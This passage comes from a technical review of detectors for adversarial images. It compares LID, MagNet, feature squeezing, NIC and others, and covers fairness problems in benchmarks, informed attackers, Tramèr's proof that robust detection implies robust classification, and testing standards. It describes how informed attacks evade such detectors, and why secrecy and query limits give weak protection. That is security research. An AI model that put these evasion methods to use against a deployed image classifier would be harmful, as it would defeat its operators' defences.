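Some of these ratings are hard to accept. Feature squeezing with three squeezers runs the classifier four times per image and gets a delay rating of "moderate", while Bayesian uncertainty, as Feinman's group designed it, runs it 50 times and gets "very small". LID needs the activations of clean images in every layer to find neighbours, so it must store or recompute them. Deep neural rejection and SFAD cannot finish until the victim's last layers have produced their output, so their rating of "none" can only mean the extra delay is short.

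NIC's high ratings are easier to support, since it needs new models for every layer. Aldahdooh's group skipped the grey-box tests of NIC in their review because of how much training it requires.

*A Few Large Shifts* measures how many parameters and arithmetic operations some newer detectors add to a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 1.7 million parameters. The detector proposed in that paper adds 2.6 million parameters and 0.49 billion operations per image. Another detector, which builds a graph of neighbouring images, adds more parameters (8.3 million) but fewer operations (0.29 billion).

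### Reviewers who designed two of the detectors

Three of the review's four authors designed SFAD, and the fourth, Fezza, helped design the NSS detector, so all four have an interest in the outcome. This doesn't show that they distorted it. They published poor results for both detectors, including SFAD's failures against PGD, and released their code so others can repeat the tests.

Unequal tuning is a more likely problem. The group searched for good settings for the NSS detector's support vector machine, but used fixed settings for the support vector machines in deep neural rejection and didn't tune NIC's one-class models. They trained the NSS detector on the whole test set and chose SFAD's settings separately for different datasets. Each decision may have had a practical reason, but together they favour the group's own detectors. SFAD's lead over deep neural rejection is therefore less certain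 than a pattern within one detector's results, such as SFAD's weakness against PGD, which no one had a reason to exaggerate.

### Why the original papers' figures cannot be ranked

The review also rates detectors by the results in their original papers, with five stars for detection of 90% or more and one star for anything below 50%. LID gets five stars on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Deep neural rejection gets two on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, so it looks like one of the worst detectors in the table.

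The two ratings come from different tests. Sotgiu's group attacked deep neural rejection with a version of PGD that took the detector into account, whereas LID's stars come from attacks that didn't take LID into account. A detector can therefore lose stars because its inventors tested it more severely. The papers also report different quantities, such as the AUC or the combined accuracy of detection and repair, and allow different false positive rates. Aldahdooh and colleagues say they used stars instead of exact numbers because the papers differ in classifiers, datasets and attacks, but readers can still rank detectors by stars.

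On the same star scale, the review's white-box averages would lower LID from five stars to three on MNIST and from five to two on CIFAR-10. MagNet would fall from five to three on MNIST and from four to one on CIFAR-10, partly because the review tested only a reduced version. Deep neural rejection would keep its two stars on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, even though these attackers ignored it. The severity of its original test therefore doesn't fully explain its low rating, but LID's advantage over it would shrink to one star on each dataset.

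### Comparisons from 2024 to 2026

Later comparisons don't reproduce the review's order. *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tests four of the seven detectors on LeNet, a small MNIST classifier, alongside its own detector. It sets every detector to a false positive rate of 5%, which removes one of the main problems with the review. LID appears in two versions:

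| MNIST, 5% false positives | LID | MagNet | Feature squeezing | NIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 60–65% | 30% | 99% | 50% |
| PGD | 30–38% | 8% | 100% | 16% |
| JSMA | 81–86% | 24% | 100% | 70% |

Feature squeezing does well on MNIST in both comparisons. NIC falls from nearly 100% in the review to as low as 16%, and MagNet from 100% on FGSM to 30%. The stricter threshold can't explain NIC's fall, because its AUC on PGD was only 0.71, so its scores ranked many clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. Differences in the classifier, the attack settings or the implementation of NIC could be responsible. NIC's original paper also reported 100% on MNIST, so one poor retest isn't conclusive, but it shows that the result is not easy to reproduce in a different setup.

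A detector tested under its original name can also differ greatly from the original method. Kaul and colleagues reduced feature squeezing to one 2 × 2 median filter and set its threshold to flag 20% of clean training images, four times the rate Xu's group aimed for. If half of the test images are clean and the detector flags 20% of those clean images, its accuracy can't exceed 90%. The accuracies they report, 86% on CW and 61% on FGSM, would then correspond to detection rates of 92% and 42%.

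*Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (2024) also changes the method, by training a logistic regression on 80% of the measurements from each detector, including feature squeezing and LID. This makes the comparison fairer, but it turns feature squeezing into a supervised detector, which removes one of its main advantages.

LID remains a common baseline on large images. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compares its detector with two baselines, LID and a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, on ImageNet images attacked with Diff-PGD. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image lies from a group relative to the group's spread.

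*A Few Large Shifts* shows how much LID depends on its training attacks. The table gives its AUC when the training set included the tested attack and when it did not:

| Classifier and attack | Attack in training set | Attack not in training set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110, FGSM | 0.736 | 0.711 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110, PGD | 0.680 | 0.613 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110, square attack | 0.859 | 0.662 |
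| ImageNet, DenseNet-121, FGSM | 0.992 | 0.903 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121, PGD | 0.981 | 0.526 |

The review trained LID on every attack it tested, so its white-box results for LID correspond to the more favourable column. On ImageNet, LID would do little better than guessing against PGD if the defender had not anticipated that attack. Even with CW examples in the training set, LID's AUC on CW was only 0.588 on ImageNet.

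All these classifiers are convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer instead divides the image into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *PROTEGO*, tested LID on three vision transformers with ImageNet images. Their attacks included MIM, a version of BIM that carries momentum from one step to the next, and Patch-Fool, which alters selected patches:

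| LID, AUC | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | DeiT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| PGD | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| BIM | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| MIM | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| CW | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Patch-Fool | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

FGSM and PGD were easier to detect than CW, much as in LID's results on large convolutional networks. Some of the low scores may be due to failed attacks. ViT-B/16 still labelled 51% of the images correctly after the CW attack, compared with 79% before it. If Wu and colleagues kept the unsuccessful images in the test, LID's AUC includes many that never fooled the classifier.

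Their own detector, a single trained layer that uses the transformer's summary of the image, did better than LID in every case. They say its AUC always exceeded 0.95, but their table includes values of 0.925 and 0.931 for ViT-B/32. Like LID, the detector learns from adversarial examples, and they acknowledge that it doesn't transfer well between models. Of the seven detectors, they report results only for LID, so their experiment doesn't show how the other six would perform on vision transformers.

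## Detectors against attackers who know of them

No attacker in the review by Aldahdooh and colleagues knew about the detectors, so its detection rates are upper bounds on the rates against attackers who do know. An informed attacker can run the same attacks as an unaware one and look for better attacks if the detector catches those.

Suppose a detector flags 98 of 100 images made by a standard attack. Each original photograph has many other altered versions within the same distance limit, and some of those also fool the classifier. If the detector flags only 10 of 100 such versions, an attacker who knows the detector will send those instead, and detection will fall from 98% to 10%. In the review, LID's detection of PGD images fell even more steeply when the images were made using a substitute network, and an attacker with full knowledge can also use one.

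A test with an informed attacker also gives only an upper bound, because the attack may be weak.

### Accuracy curves for deep neural rejection

Sotgiu and colleagues measured how quickly their detector fails as the attacker is allowed to make larger changes to the image. For each L2 limit ε on the change, they altered every test image with an attack that took the detector into account and measured accuracy, again counting rejections of altered images as correct.

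The curves show average accuracy over five runs, each with 1,000 test images per dataset, for three systems: the bare classifier, neural rejection on the last layer only, and deep neural rejection. Under attack, the bare classifier is less accurate than the other two on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Deep neural rejection loses accuracy most gradually, but its lead over last-layer rejection is small.

All three systems inevitably fail if the limit is large enough, because an attacker with no limit could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Sotgiu's group therefore argue that a test should measure the distance at which a defence fails and check that this distance is larger than for rival defences. If accuracy stays above zero even for huge changes, the attack has probably missed some adversarial examples.

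The group's example attacks on CIFAR-10 limit the distance to 0.2, which allows a root-mean-square change of less than one of the 255 steps per colour value. *Indicators of Attack Failure* later found faults in how the group ran the attack, so the true curves may be lower than the published ones.

### The informed attack on feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues tested an informed attacker on MNIST only, using their best joint detector and the same 100 digits as before. With no limit on the size of the change, the attacker succeeded on 68% of the digits when any wrong label would do, 44% when the target was the next label, and 24% when it was the least likely label.

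These attack success rates are suspiciously low by the standard Sotgiu's group set out. An attacker who is allowed to change the image without limit should succeed every time, so the attack must have failed to find many adversarial images that would have worked.

Xu's group object to counting such images because many of the altered digits looked strange or were unrecognisable. On average, the most heavily changed pixel moved by 0.79 to 0.89 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the group clipped every change to an L∞ limit of 0.3, the attack's success rate fell to 1% for any wrong label and 0% for both targets. But they applied this limit to images from an attack that was not designed to stay within it. An attack that was might have done better, so the 1% is weak evidence of safety.

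### MagNet's choice among eight autoencoders

MagNet's designers accepted that an attacker who knows everything about the system can defeat it. They reasoned that MagNet and the classifier together form a new classifier, and that nobody knows how to build a classifier that has no adversarial examples. To defend against a slightly less informed attacker, they borrowed the idea of using randomness from cryptography. The defender trains many autoencoders and picks one at random, perhaps a new one for every image.

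"MagNet: A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples" reports training eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for resembling one another. When the attacker prepared images for the same autoencoder the defender used, classification accuracy on those images was almost 0%. When the defender used a different one, accuracy was usually between 91% and 94%. When the defender chose among the eight at random, it was about 81%.

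The 81% follows almost entirely from the number of autoencoders. The attacker guesses the right autoencoder one time in eight, and 7/8 of 92.5% is 81%. By the same reasoning, a hundred autoencoders would give about 92%, but only if an image made for one of them seldom works on the others. The experiment tested only MagNet's reformer, not its detectors, so it doesn't measure detection.

### The other four detectors

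Researchers have also tested NIC and LID against attacks designed to evade them. The tests of the scene-statistics detector and SFAD described above included no such attack, so SFAD may not outperform deep neural rejection against one.

### Independent tests

Other researchers have tested three of the seven detectors against informed attackers, with much worse results for the defenders.

- Feature squeezing: He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that an attacker with full knowledge succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried, so an image can fool the classifier and still get a similar prediction after squeezing.
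- MagNet: in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, an attacker who lacked only MagNet's trained parameters succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images, so images that fool one set of autoencoders do tend to fool another.
- LID: *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that a fully informed attacker cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5% at an L∞ limit of 0.031, so adversarial examples need not have an unusually high local dimension.

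For comparison, an adversarially trained classifier in the same LID study kept 47% accuracy at the same limit.

Xu et al. replied to the first result that He et al. had tested the earlier version of feature squeezing, which had a much higher threshold, and had used a different classifier. This objection is fair for MNIST, where the stricter detector did lower the attack's success rate. It is less convincing for CIFAR-10, where the successful adversarial images had an average score of 0.168 and the original images averaged 0.225. A threshold strict enough to catch a typical attack would also have rejected many clean photographs.

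The LID result needs a different qualification because, as *Obfuscated Gradients* notes, Xingjun Ma's group proposed LID as a way to characterise and detect adversarial examples, not as a defence as such. A measurement can describe existing attacks well and still be unsafe to rely on for rejecting new ones.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a reason to expect such failures even without bad luck or poor design. Tramèr proves that anyone with a robust detector can use it to build a robust classifier, although the classifier may be too slow to use.

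In this argument, "detector" means the whole system, which either rejects an image or labels it. It is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other image within ε of x.

The new classifier receives an image x̂, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2 from x. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the detector's label. Otherwise, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for any image x′ that the detector accepts, and returns the label of x′.

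The label is correct for two reasons. There is always something to find, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. And whatever the search finds is close to x, since by the triangle inequality

distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector is robust at distance ε, so it cannot have accepted x′ with a wrong label.

Suppose images lie along a line, with a clean cat image at 0, and let ε be 0.4. An attacker moves the image to 0.15, where the detector rejects it. The classifier searches from −0.05 to 0.35 and finds an image at 0.02 that the detector accepts. Every point in that range is within 0.4 of the clean image, so the detector can't have accepted any of them as a dog.

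Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender writes 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect two flipped digits, because two flips never turn one code word into the other, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest code word. Detection of adversarial examples likewise works at about twice the distance of correction.

The search is difficult because there are far too many images to check. When ε = 8/255, the search radius is 4/255, and each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels within it. This gives up to about 10^2931 images. Some searches might succeed quickly, but when the detector uses a deep network, no known efficient method is guaranteed to succeed.

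The argument also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that rejects an image if any other image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose this detector accepted an image with a wrong label at distance ε from x. The classifier would have to give the point halfway between them the wrong label, because it is within ε/2 of the accepted image, and also the right label, because it is within ε/2 of x, which is impossible. This detector is just as slow, and it also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

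### What high detection rates imply

The construction needs no new training data, only more computation when it labels an image. Tramèr argues that extra computation is unlikely to help much, because a shortage of data seems to hold robust classifiers back. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images and still do much worse on new ones. A detector that implies a far better classifier, even a slow one, therefore deserves doubt.

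He applied this test to 14 published detectors. For each, he estimated the share of images on which the system was robust at distance ε and compared it with the share for the best robust classifiers of the time at ε/2. For 12 of the 14, the detection results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. The table lists the detectors in this comparison.

| Detector | Dataset | ε for the detector | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at ε/2 |
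|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| NIC | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | at least 68% | 55% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |

Where a paper gave only separate error rates, Tramèr subtracted their sum from 100% to estimate accuracy. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, he subtracted a 5% error rate on clean images, 20% false positives and 19% missed attacks, which left 56%. The true accuracy could be higher, since one image may count towards two kinds of error. The best classifier at half the distance had an accuracy of 10%.

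Most of these papers tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case. Not all the designers claimed that much. Xu and colleagues, for example, wrote that they could not guarantee safety against an informed attacker. The comparison shows that feature squeezing's detection rates would be implausible if they applied to every attack within the limit, but not that it failed to catch the attacks in its own tests.

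The weakest step in the argument is the claim about computation. Tramèr says he doesn't know whether slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones, and if they can, a good detector wouldn't necessarily imply anything surprising.

Defences with mathematical guarantees give the theory some support. At the time, the best proven accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 39% for a classifier at an L∞ limit of 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255, almost the same accuracy at twice the distance. Similarly, the best classifier at 8/255 reached 33% and the best detector at 16/255 reached 32%. Tramèr warns that such defences are a less meaningful test of the theory, because extra computation clearly does help to prove robustness.

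The proof also depends on the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not obey this rule, so the proof doesn't cover attacks like the rectangles and trojan triggers that NIC caught.

### Keeping the detector secret or random

The MagNet result is strong evidence against relying on secrecy about how a detector works, since the attacker succeeded almost every time without having MagNet's trained parameters. The existence of a detector is also hard to hide, because anyone who sends an image can see whether the system rejected it.

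Randomness is a better idea, because the defender can publish the whole design and still keep each choice unpredictable. Xu's group tried this with the 1-bit squeezer by drawing its cutoff at random around 0.5 instead of fixing it there. The table gives the attacker's success rate on MNIST, again with no limit on the change:

| | Any wrong label | Next label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
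| Fixed cutoff | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Random cutoff, attacker not prepared for it | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Random cutoff, attacker prepared for it | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

Randomness cut the success rates by about two-thirds, but most of this benefit disappeared once the attacker expected the randomness. When aiming for the least likely label, the prepared attacker did slightly better than against the fixed cutoff. But the changes to the digits became larger, and the average L2 distance for attacks aiming for any wrong label rose from 2.80 to 3.63.

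The same question applies to the secret rounding bits in the 2026 detector by Kaul and colleagues. Testing such a detector requires an attacker who prepares for many possible secrets, because an attacker who prepares for only one will look weaker than a real opponent.

### Making attacks more expensive

Even a detector that an attacker can beat may be useful if it forces the attacker to change the image more. The next table compares the average L2 change that informed attackers needed with and without a detector. "Three others" is a combination of three detectors that He and colleagues also tested, including the kernel density method of Feinman's group.

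| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, earlier version | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 | 3.4 times |
| Feature squeezing, earlier version | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 2.8 times |
| MagNet | MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 | 1.4 times |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.5 times |
| Three others | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 1.6 times |

The rows show that the benefit depends on the kind of image. On MNIST, an L2 change of 4.76 averages about 43 of the 255 grey levels per pixel, which a person would notice. On CIFAR-10, a change of 0.60 averages less than three levels, which a person would probably miss. The rows can't be used to rank MagNet against feature squeezing, because only the MagNet attacks had to produce a particular wrong label.

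The visible changes in successful attacks hinder an attacker only if someone looks at the images. They give little protection to an online service that labels millions of images without human review.

Combining detectors adds less protection than one might expect. He et al. tested three detectors and found that images made to evade either of the other two also evaded the kernel density detector more than 90% of the time. An attacker who can evade one detector may therefore need little extra effort to evade another.

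The attack on feature squeezing also took longer, about 20 seconds per digit, or 60 times as long as the ordinary CW attack. At that speed, one machine can process a thousand digits in less than six hours. The delay might matter to an attacker who must alter live video, but hardly to one who can prepare a single image in advance.

### Limiting the attacker's attempts

A detector could be more useful against an attacker who has no copy of the system and must learn about it by sending it images. Feature squeezing raises an alarm on 20% of failed attacks on MNIST. If alarms are independent, an attacker has an 11% chance of sending ten failed attacks without raising an alarm, and a 1% chance of sending twenty.

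The calculation is optimistic because the 20% comes from attackers who were unaware of the detector, and attackers who know of it may produce failures that look more ordinary. Successive attempts in a search also tend to resemble one another, so if the detector misses the first, it may well miss the next. An attacker can spread the attempts over several accounts, or do most of the search on their own copy of the classifier and send only the finished image. Detecting the attempts also doesn't help if the classifier runs on a device that the attacker owns.

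### Standards for testing a detector

The burden of proof is unequal. One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, while a designer has to show that no attack succeeds. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists signs that a test has used a poor attack and so overstates a defence:

- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- An attacker without access to the gradients does better than one with full access.
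- The attack fails on some images even with no limit on the change.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the attack missed.
- A larger limit doesn't raise the success rate.

SFAD's results on CIFAR-10 come close to showing the second sign, since PGD images made on substitute networks evaded it far more often than those made on the victim classifier. This direct attack was evidently far from the strongest available, so SFAD's detection rate against it is weak evidence of how the detector would perform in the worst case.

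The strength of the attack matters as much as its type. Sharma and Chen used stronger attacks on feature squeezing that made little visible change to the images. They recommend testing at the highest strength that still leaves the image looking like the original. If a designer assumes that the attacker doesn't know the defence's parameters, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* recommends testing with attacks developed on a copy of the defence, not just on the unprotected classifier.

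Tramèr asks designers to report the share of images on which the whole system is robust, counting rejected clean images as errors. Unlike an AUC, this figure could be compared directly with that of a robust classifier at half the distance. He also points out that detectors lack the shared benchmarks and long-standing baselines that robust classification has.

A proof avoids the problem of choosing which attack to test against. SPADE's 2025 guarantee, for example, holds no matter what the attacker knows, though it can be too weak to be useful.

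Most new detectors still start from an observed difference between clean and attacked images. *GradID* (2025) looks for one in the gradients with respect to the classifier's weights, by estimating how many dimensions these gradients span. LID makes a similar estimate from the images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) retested ten earlier detectors and concluded that the properties they relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. Evaluations of a new detector should therefore focus on whether an attacker can remove the difference it measures and still fool the classifier.
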